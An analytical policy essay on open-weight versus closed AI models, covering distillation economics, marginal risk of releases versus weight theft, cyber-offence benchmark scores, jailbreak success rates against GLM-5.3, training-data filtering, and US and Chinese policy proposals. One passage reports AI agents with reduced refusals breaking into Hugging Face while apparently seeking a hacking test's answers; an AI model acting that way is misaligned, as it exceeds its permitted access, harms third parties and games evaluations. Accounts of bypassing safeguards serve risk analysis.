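The economic case against copying is that nobody will pay to develop a frontier model if competitors can soon offer something similar. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train, earns $200 million a month after serving costs, and becomes outdated after seven months. Without competition it earns $1.4 billion, so it is worth building. If a close substitute appears after four months and cuts the monthly income to $50 million, the model earns only $950 million. That is less than it cost to train, so a developer that expects this will not build it.

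In the example, it makes no difference whether the substitute's maker copied anything. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, publicly complained that open-weight models reduce frontier developers' commercial returns, but he accepted that distillation could not account for K3's performance. Moonshot AI had to answer both this complaint and the one about distillation that week. If Ball is right, frontier developers would still suffer most of the loss even if they could prevent distillation completely. Copying strengthens the incentive argument only to the extent that it makes substitutes arrive sooner, or makes them better or cheaper.

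If the argument is right, investment should be lower than it would have been without the substitutes. In the argument's stronger public form, investment should actually decline, which has not happened. Anthropic raised $3.5 billion from investors in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1, followed by $13 billion that September and $30 billion in February 2026. Its annualized revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, and it took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By Taboga's figures, use of the four leading American developers' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold in the 18 months after R1. Nvidia's growing chip sales are also evidence against a decline, although part of that spending was for running models rather than training new ones.

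The companies that supposedly benefit from copying have earned much less than the leading American developers. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the combined income of China's six leading AI companies at about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. In June 2026, Moonshot was taking in about $300 million a year, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue. These developers can have directly taken only a small share of the American companies' potential sales. That doesn't include what other companies earned by hosting open models, or any price cuts that open models forced on OpenAI and Anthropic.

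These figures refute the prediction of a collapse but not the weaker prediction, because demand for AI grew so fast that investment could have risen even if copying held it back. Investors may also be paying for products, data and customer relationships that distillation cannot reproduce. And competition can encourage investment, because a developer whose lead lasts only a few months has to keep releasing better models to earn anything. Within days of K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it, although Anthropic had probably finished most of the work before K3 appeared.

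A slowdown could still come later. In mid-2026 OpenAI was still losing money and Anthropic was only beginning to make an operating profit, so investors in both were counting mainly on future profits. If prices for frontier models fell as far as prices for routine work, those profits might never come. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute told TechCrunch that if American models stopped improving, Chinese developers would still make progress, but more slowly.

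## How the dangers of released weights compare with those of stolen ones

Lost profits mainly hurt developers and their investors. Other people have more to fear from what a thief might do with a model, such as break into a hospital's computers. If that danger justifies guarding weights, publishing them may look reckless, because it gives every potential thief the files for free. After either a theft or a release, the developer permanently loses control of the model, and a skilled holder can train it to stop refusing harmful requests.

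This is a good argument against publishing the models that developers are trying to protect from theft. It is weaker against most releases, because open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months and a thief would want the best. Release and theft also differ in who else gets the model and how much warning people have.

| | Release | Theft of a closed model on sale | Theft of an unreleased model |
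|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the weights | Anyone | The thief, and anyone the thief chooses | The thief, and anyone the thief chooses |
| Ability | Usually some months behind the best closed models | At or near the best on sale | Possibly beyond anything on sale |
| Can defenders use the model too? | Yes, on their own terms | Yes, within the developer's restrictions | Only those the developer selects |
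| Tests beforehand | From thorough to none | Usually many, but partly of safeguards that the thief leaves behind | Perhaps unfinished |
| Do defenders know that attackers may have it? | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |

Few people own enough chips to run the largest models, so most would use a hosting company, which can monitor for abuse and close accounts if it chooses. A well-funded criminal group could avoid this oversight by renting chips and running the model itself.

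A stolen model is stronger than an openly released one, but fewer people get to use it. A leading intelligence agency already employs expert hackers, so a stolen model would mostly make them faster, whereas a free model might let a small gang attempt something it could not do before. But the agency might attack power grids or military networks, which most gangs have little reason to target. It is hard to say in general whether theft or release is worse, because the answer depends heavily on what each group could already do.

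### Marginal risk

Researchers call the harm that a release adds its marginal risk. It is the harm to expect if the developer publishes the weights, minus the harm to expect if it doesn't:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues built a framework around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They asked researchers to start with a specific threat, work out how serious it already was and how well existing defences worked against it, and only then estimate what open models added. They found that the research at the time was insufficient to do this for most threats. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, used similar reasoning to advise the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to keep collecting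 evidence in case restrictions became necessary.

The second term in the formula causes most of the disagreement, because nobody observes the world in which the developer kept the weights. The right comparison is with what an attacker could actually have used in that world. Suppose a new open model is better at hacking than any earlier open model, but only as good as a closed model already on sale. Its release adds to the danger compared with earlier open models, but seems to add nothing if attackers could have used the closed model instead. If the closed model's safeguards would have stopped them, the release may add a lot.

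The baseline also rises with each release. If every new open model is allowed to be 5% more dangerous than the last, a dozen releases could make the best one about 80% more dangerous, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own release added little.

The definition of marginal risk also applies to theft. Releasing weights lowers the marginal risk of later thefts, but only because the release has already given away the abilities a thief would gain, so it hardly improves safety.

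### From gpt-oss to Kimi K3

OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model until it refused almost nothing, then trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

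Even this version generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's open R1 with web browsing. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that a release would add a little to what open models could do in biology, and OpenAI released the model.

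OpenAI's researchers did not give competing open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what those models could already do. They also compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 without refusals, as a stand-in for what a determined attacker might get out of o3. The public could not buy that version, so this comparison probably understated what gpt-oss added.

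Tse and colleagues now consider worst-case tests of this kind necessary before an open release, but practice varies. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It had published GLM-5.2 three weeks before the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its own assessment.

By 2026 government institutes were regularly testing open models, mostly for hacking ability. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards taking over the target by running its own code there. In another, The Last Ones, the model starts inside a simulated company network of about 20 machines and tries to complete a 32-step attack that would take a human expert around 20 hours. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published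 joint results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot was due to publish the weights. The table combines figures from UK AISI / CAISI (2026) and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Model | ExploitBench score | Flaws that led to a full takeover | Average steps completed in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 24% | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 32% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
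| Leading US closed models, on average | 76% | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once somebody had given it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so a well-run company would be harder to attack. The security firm Irregular also found K3 more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* records no confirmed success on the hardest set of tasks.

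The large gap in hacking is surprising because K3 was close to the best closed models on general tests. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible reason. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so anyone collecting Claude's answers to train another model would have got few examples of that skill. If this is right, safeguards keep dangerous abilities from distillers as well as ordinary users. Someone who stole the weights would still get everything the model learned.

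A low price also makes a weaker model more dangerous, because an attacker can use it more often. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out five months later and did about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost 28 cents. But DeepSeek did worse than older Claude models on The Last Ones, so its low price helps mainly with the simpler parts of an attack.

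These institutes have published much less about biology. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so the result shows that the model's refusals were weak but not how much it would help someone make a weapon. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking questions, but it never refused any of the ten exploit-writing tasks that did not state a malicious purpose.

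### GLM-5.3

The gap in hacking ability soon narrowed. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete attacks on software by itself, and limited access to trusted defenders. Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 in August, at first only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's weights were public by early September.

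In tests by Anthropic's researchers on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into a working exploit in eight hours. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

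*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude with its safeguards on. It concludes that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do, but that defenders can benefit too.

Anthropic sells a competing closed model and chose the tests, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the comparison with Mythos Preview is specific, and CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The claim about Claude is more doubtful, because outside researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 within weeks of its first release. Attackers without GLM-5.3 may therefore have had more help than Anthropic's test implies.

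Lambert replied on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its weights were released. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against the fear of an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is short, and victims often cannot tell which model an attacker used. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of catastrophic misuse of open models so far is not evidence of safety. That goes slightly too far, since each month without such misuse is some evidence, but the models available before GLM-5.3 were much weaker.

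### Taking hacking out of the training data

Instead of relying on refusals, a developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), security material in the general training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning had unintentionally been making the model better at hacking. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

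Moonshot then compared the released Kimi K3.1 Pro with a version trained without the removal of hacking skills, a test that other developers rarely publish. Each model got the source code, a short hint and three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for two other open models on the same test.

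| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal undid only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. Persistence could also make up for much of it. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the removal lowered that chance from 54% to 43%, and five attempts with the released model would succeed more often than three with the other version. (Real tasks differ in difficulty, so extra attempts would help less than this.)

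The removal looks better when judged by marginal risk. The released model scored below DeepSeek's, which was already available, while the unfiltered version would have become the best open model on this test. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". According to Maier, Moonshot says that K3.1 Pro stays behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. That rule uses closed models as the baseline, so it does not account for the protection that their safeguards provide.

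It is unclear how well removing dangerous training data works once someone trains the model further to regain the missing skill. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences whose developers had left out dangerous data, and found that an attacker might still recover harmful abilities. Filtering has sometimes worked better in language models. But OpenAI roughly halved several sets of biology data for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found the model no worse at biology than a comparable one trained without that reduction. Developers may have to remove far more than half of such data, and lose some useful knowledge with it.

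### The defenders' case

Defenders can use open models as well, as Hugging Face did to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. It had first tried other models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands, and they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

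Hugging Face instead ran the open GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. The records, which contained stolen passwords and keys, also never left its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recommends that other organisations choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. At the time, the company did not know who had attacked it or which model the attacker had used.

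On 21 July OpenAI admitted that the agents ran on closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, whose refusals it had reduced for a hacking test. ITPro's *An 'unprecedented cyber incident'* reports that the agents had been looking for the test's answers. Three days later Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published a letter supporting open models, which warned that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in AsiaOne, 2026). The incident supports that warning but doesn't show that open models are safer.

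Open models have one strong advantage for defenders. The victim of an attack needs immediate help from a model that will handle dangerous material and keep secrets in-house, and an open model can provide that without anyone's permission. But the model Hugging Face used to sort through records, GLM-5.2, was some months behind the best models, so a rule that allowed only such models to be open would have preserved this benefit. Closed developers could also provide some of it by approving defenders in advance. OpenAI gave Hugging Face that kind of access after the attack. Hugging Face itself says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

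To find flaws before attackers do, defenders benefit from both the best model and an early start. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while the defender has to find it, write a repair and persuade everyone to install it. If both sides get a strong model on the same day, the attacker may be ready first. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, which gave defenders a head start of several months, and in that time they found over 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. A simultaneous release would have removed that head start but reached many more defenders, including the small teams that maintain old and neglected code, whom Moonshot mentions in its defence of open weights.

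This argument is weaker for biology. A company can fix a program in days, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer, so equal access to a model would probably favour the attacker.

Theft is worse for defenders than either a restricted or an open release, because it gives them no new tool and they may not know that they need to hurry.

### What a thief gains in time

How much a theft adds depends on when it happens. Suppose open models reach the abilities of a closed model *L* months after its release, and a thief copies the closed model's weights *a* months after that release. (For an unreleased model, *a* is negative.) The thief then has the model without its safeguards for

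*L* − *a*

months before anyone can download something as good. AISI estimated *L* at four to seven months for hacking.

| When the thief copies the weights | Lead if open models trail by 4 months | Lead if they trail by 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months before release | 7 months | 10 months |
| On the day of release | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months after release | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months after release | None | 1 month |

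Someone who steals a model already on sale therefore gains a head start roughly equal to the lag between closed and open models, and less as the model ages. Stealing an unreleased model gives the thief extra time, and the model may also have abilities that defenders have not begun to prepare for. Mythos Preview fits the estimate for hacking fairly well. A spy who copied it when Anthropic announced it in April would have had about five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Most of the 10,000 flaws would still have been unfixed at the start of that period.

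The formula leaves out some lasting gains. A government could use a stolen model to speed up its own AI research. A spy who stayed inside a company could copy each new model, so the lead would never run out. The formula also assumes that developers keep publishing strong models. If they stopped, *L* would grow, and every theft would be worth more to the thief.

The comparison also depends on which ability *L* refers to. K3 was close to the frontier on general tests but far behind in hacking, so a thief who wanted a hacking tool would still have gained a lot by stealing a closed model that K3 seemed to match. A developer deciding how closely to guard an older model should compare it with open models on the dangerous tasks themselves.

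### Which weights need the strongest protection

On this reasoning, developers should protect unreleased models most, especially those with new abilities in hacking or biology. Models on sale need strong protection against misuse for their first months. After that, the reasons for guarding them are mostly commercial, unless open models still lag on some dangerous task. Unreleased models are easier to isolate than models on sale, but protecting them well enough is still hard. OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's SL3, and the attacker most likely to try to steal such a model would be a government able to use it.

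An employee who leaked an unreleased model online would give everyone a more capable model than any on sale, before defenders had a chance to use it. Such a leak would combine the wide availability of released weights with the capability of stolen ones, so controls on insiders matter even if foreign governments are more likely to steal weights.

Some of the most dangerous weights belong to versions that developers make only for testing. OpenAI reduced the refusals of the models that broke into Hugging Face, and its researchers made the altered gpt-oss, whose weights they did not publish. Even Moonshot, which gives away its best models, has a version to protect. Anyone who stole the K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5% would get the skills that the company removed before release.

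## What proposed policies would do to customers and to theft

Governments have responded to these dangers mainly with measures against Chinese AI companies. Many of these measures, such as banning the use of K3, would leave customers with fewer alternatives to closed models without making the weights of American models such as Claude any harder to steal.

### Three things that one ban can confuse

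A government that bans "DeepSeek" may be worried about the company's online service, the model itself or how the company trained it, and each worry calls for a different response.

| | What could go wrong | What a customer can do | What a government can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's online service | Customers' data reaches China | Run the weights on other hardware | Ban the service |
| The weights on a customer's own hardware | Hidden faults or political bias | Test the model and keep it away from sensitive systems | Restrict the model in those systems |
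| The way the company trained the model | The company got another model's answers by fraud | Very little | Penalise the company |

Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems, and in July 2025 Czechia banned its services in public administration, both mainly because of concerns about data. Those concerns do not apply when an agency runs a copy of the weights on its own machines, because the copy sends nothing to DeepSeek.

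The US Department of Homeland Security went further in an order issued in late July 2026 and published in October. Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. The quoted phrase seems to include American software that runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers. The department warned that the models themselves might contain malware, but the evidence it cited was security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

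The scope of "developed using" is also unclear. Asia Times reports that Inkling, an American model from Thinking Machines, has a design that largely follows DeepSeek-V3's, so an agency could reasonably be unsure whether the order covers it.

### Bans on government use

The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in June 2025, would replace bans on single companies with a list. According to Profit by Pakistan Today's *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to ban Chinese AI from federal use* (2025), a federal council would list AI models developed in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and agencies could not buy or use the listed models without an exemption. The bill had evidently not become law by 20 November 2026, when two Republican committee chairmen in the House recommended much the same ban. Pending bills expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

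The chairmen would extend the ban to federal contract work and to sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also found that the United States has no open-weight models that match the Chinese ones on price and performance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. If they are right, customers covered by the ban would have no equal replacement. In the earlier bargaining example, if the best permitted open model were worth 5 instead of 8, the price of the closed model would rise from 3 to 4.5 with an equal split, or from 4 to 6 under the outside option principle.

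Government contractors might drop Chinese models entirely, even if they could still use them for other customers, because maintaining two versions of a product is expensive. In Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution warns that a ban on freely available models could conflict with constitutional protection of speech. He and another analyst think purchasing rules would be more workable. Such rules may avoid a court case and still have much of a ban's effect on companies with federal business.

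These policies would do little about theft or misuse. In a statement for Anthropic on 27 July, Dario Amodei pointed out that people who want to misuse a model are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. A ban does protect agencies' data and keep any hidden faults out of sensitive systems. A narrower rule could provide most of that protection by banning the online services and letting agencies run tested weights on isolated machines for low-risk work. Airbnb already does something similar, using a few Chinese open models only through approved American providers.

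### Penalties for distillation

SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business in July 2026 that the government would examine leading Chinese open-weight models and could sanction developers that had stolen from American companies. By early December the government had announced no such penalty. If it acts, the effect on customers will depend on which penalty it chooses.

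A company on the Commerce Department's Entity List generally needs a licence to obtain products covered by American export rules, and officials refuse these licences by default (Tom's Hardware, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). A listing does not by itself forbid anyone to use the company's models. The department listed Z.AI in January 2025, and American companies were still adopting its GLM models in 2026.

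Blocking sanctions are much harsher because they forbid Americans to deal with the company at all. Large hosts that have agreements with Moonshot would probably have to stop offering K3, so small customers would lose the model before customers that run it internally.

Congress has considered making these penalties routine. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act by 43 votes to 0 in April 2026, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. As introduced, the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026) would have the State Department publish a list of foreign companies that carry out "model extraction attacks". A committee of officials would decide whether to add those companies to the Entity List, and the president could block their property.

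Despite the bill's title, its definition of an attack covers distillation but not the theft of weights. An attacker must query the model, and someone who copies files from a server does not. Existing laws on hacking and trade secrets cover that person. The bill's opening section blurs the difference by listing weights among the things extraction attacks acquire.

The bill's definition of an attack includes using fake accounts. It also includes paying honestly for answers and then training another model on them against the developer's terms. Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank that generally supports the bill, objects that this makes the definition too broad. The bill applies to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, not only those from China and Russia. A German company that trained a cheap model on GPT-5.6's answers against OpenAI's terms could be put on a public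 list alongside Moonshot. An American company that did the same could not be listed, because the bill covers only foreign persons.

Closed developers write those terms, so they would partly decide which efforts by their foreign customers to become independent count as attacks. Congress could avoid most of this problem by limiting the definition to fraud and the evasion of access controls. The narrower definition would still cover the fake accounts Anthropic described.

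Senator Bill Hagerty introduced another distillation bill, the BLADE Act, in August, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers circulated parts of it in November for possible inclusion in the annual defence bill. But the three measures that congressional leaders had cleared for the defence bill by 4 December all concern chips and chipmaking equipment.

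### Limits on chips

Limits on computing power may affect the customer's outside option more than any rule about distillation. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires certain overseas data centres to have a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Some existing providers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

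Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents much of its computing power abroad. An anonymous source told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times). With releases every 12 months, Moonshot's newest model would be six months old on average, compared with three months now. Another source said Z.AI had missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation.

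But the supply would not stop. Z.AI released the smaller GLM-5.4 in November, and Z.AI and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on Chinese chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether those chips can sustain long training runs.

CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, opposes banning Chinese models and wants the United States to weaken their developers instead. That could leave customers worse off than a ban would. A ban affects only the people it covers, but a weakened developer such as Moonshot would publish fewer good models for customers everywhere, including in European and Asian countries that have no part in the dispute.

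Chip limits also have mixed effects on theft. A thief with few chips cannot serve a stolen model to many users or easily train a successor. But if the limits make open models fall further behind, a stolen closed model stays ahead of them for longer, which gives a government more reason to steal it.

Tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips seem likely. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that leaders of both chambers have approved attaching the AI Overwatch Act and two related measures to the defence bill, which Congress passes every year. As revised in November, the act would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China or renting them remotely to Chinese companies.

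### Export controls on the models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but exempted published weights. In May 2025, just before most of the requirements took effect, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. If the rule had survived, some foreign banks would have found it harder to get a closed model on their own servers, which would have made open models more useful to them. The rule might also have left fewer copies abroad for thieves to find, although thieves themselves would have ignored the licence requirement.

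In June 2026 the government briefly imposed a much stricter control, barring foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos and Fable. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reports that critics partly blamed the ban on the company's own warnings about AI. A foreign customer that had built its product on Fable would have lost access to the model through no fault of its own or, arguably, Anthropic's. An American order to Anthropic could not have cut off a customer running an open model on its own servers. For buyers outside the United States, this protection is probably a better reason than price to choose open weights.

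China may soon control exports too. A draft from October 2026 would restrict exports of certain advanced models, according to *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, an Associated Press report on Boston 25 News. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). Foreign customers would prefer the opposite, because they would keep easy access to the online services, which send their data to China, but might need Beijing's approval to get the weights, which would make them independent.

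The draft exempts technology that is already public and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports, so it would not restrict copies of K3. It is unknown how strictly officials would treat K3's successors. Strict licensing could keep some models with dangerous hacking skills off the internet, but it would also free American developers of closed models from their most important open competitors.

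### Required security and testing

Requiring frontier developers to reach a certain security level is the policy aimed most directly at weight theft. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser under President Biden, has argued for it. A requirement would counter developers' incentive to spend too little on protection. It would also help a developer that wants better security but fears falling behind less careful competitors, since those competitors would have to do the same work.

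A rule that slows American developers could help China, but it could also prevent a theft that would wipe out the American lead. If the lead is 12 months, a rule that delays developers by six weeks saves more of the lead than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of such a theft by more than 12.5 percentage points. If the lead is six months, the reduction has to be more than 25 points.

Customers could suffer if the cost drove out smaller developers. A programme costing $200 million a year would take about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20% of the revenue of a company with sales of $1 billion. A sensible rule would therefore cover only models whose dangerous abilities exceed those of the best open ones, since a thief gains little from stealing the rest. Even then, closed developers would probably become less willing to let customers hold copies of their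 models, because each customer's servers would have to meet the standard.

The US government has preferred voluntary measures so far. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 made clear that it did not authorise compulsory licensing of AI models, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*. A House bill from October would have a federal agency develop voluntary standards for detecting and preventing distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

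Amodei also wants compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The same test would constrain open developers more. If it showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a closed developer could add filters, then sell the model and monitor how people used it. An open developer would have to retrain the model or withhold the weights. The heavier constraint reflects a real difference in risk, but customers would get some open models later or not at all. An American law could not stop a company in China from posting weights online, so Amodei thinks testing would have to be global.

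### Public money for open models

Public funding for open models would give customers more choice without taking any model away from them. It is most useful when it goes to developers outside China, because a Chinese export ban would not affect their models. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to open models for science at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle. That sum will help research, but it will not produce a new competitor to K3 every year.

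If the government helped customers pay their AI bills, closed developers could charge more, as Xu and colleagues found in their economic model. Funding a model that anyone can host would instead give customers another alternative. The effect on theft would be small. To limit misuse, the government could make hacking and biology tests a condition of the grant, which would not need a new law.

### The letter of 24 July

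In Nvidia's public letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), supporters of open weights asked policymakers to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. Their main economic argument is that open models benefit customers.

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need strong models too, and that a prohibition would be the wrong response. This answers people who want to ban open weights, but not people who want tests before release. The signatories support rigorous evaluation, but they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Waiting until harm has been demonstrated is risky because released weights cannot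 be recalled.

The letter also defends distillation as a common way to improve and check models, and asks policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. The signatories accept that unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern and favour targeted legal and commercial remedies. Amodei also favours targeted remedies. The remaining dispute is over whether breaking a developer's terms, without any fraud, should be penalised.

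Reports differ about who signed the letter because the list grew quickly. The version published on Friday 24 July had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and IBM. That afternoon, Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) correctly described OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as absent. OpenAI had signed by Saturday, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*, and Google had joined by Monday. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) counts more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including Amazon but not Anthropic.

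### What each party stands to gain

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) suggests that a company's source of income helps predict its position. This works well for most of the parties.

| Party | Position | Interest |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells more chips when more companies run models |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Signed | Rent out computing power for open and closed models alike |
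| Google and OpenAI | Signed after publication | Sell mainly closed models, but also publish open ones; Google has a cloud business |
| Anthropic | Did not sign; opposes a ban, but wants chip limits, action against distillation and compulsory tests | Sells closed models, and would gain if Chinese competitors slowed down |
| Buyers such as DoorDash | DoorDash uses Chinese open models and signed | Lower bills and more choice |
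| US government | Supports open models but threatens Chinese developers with sanctions | Wants American companies to lead and to depend less on China |
| Chinese government | Rejects the accusations of distillation; has drafted export controls | Wants Chinese models to spread abroad without giving away its best technology |

OpenAI and Google fit the pattern least well. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) observes that their signing left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that all three depend on. But signing required little of them, since the letter does not oblige anyone to publish a model.

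None of these interests shows that an argument is wrong. Nvidia would support open weights whether or not they made anyone safer, so its signature is weak evidence that they do. But Hugging Face's experience supports Nvidia's claim that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves. Buyers are also biased, because they benefit from low prices while someone else may suffer an attack that a released model makes possible.

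Admissions that go against a party's interest deserve more weight. The letter's signatories admit that released weights carry risks that closed ones don't. Amodei admits that open weights strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and that banning Chinese ones would shield American AI companies from that competition. His support for chip limits is less persuasive because the limits would hold back Anthropic's competitors. But Moonshot itself expects longer gaps between releases, which suggests he is right that the limits would work.
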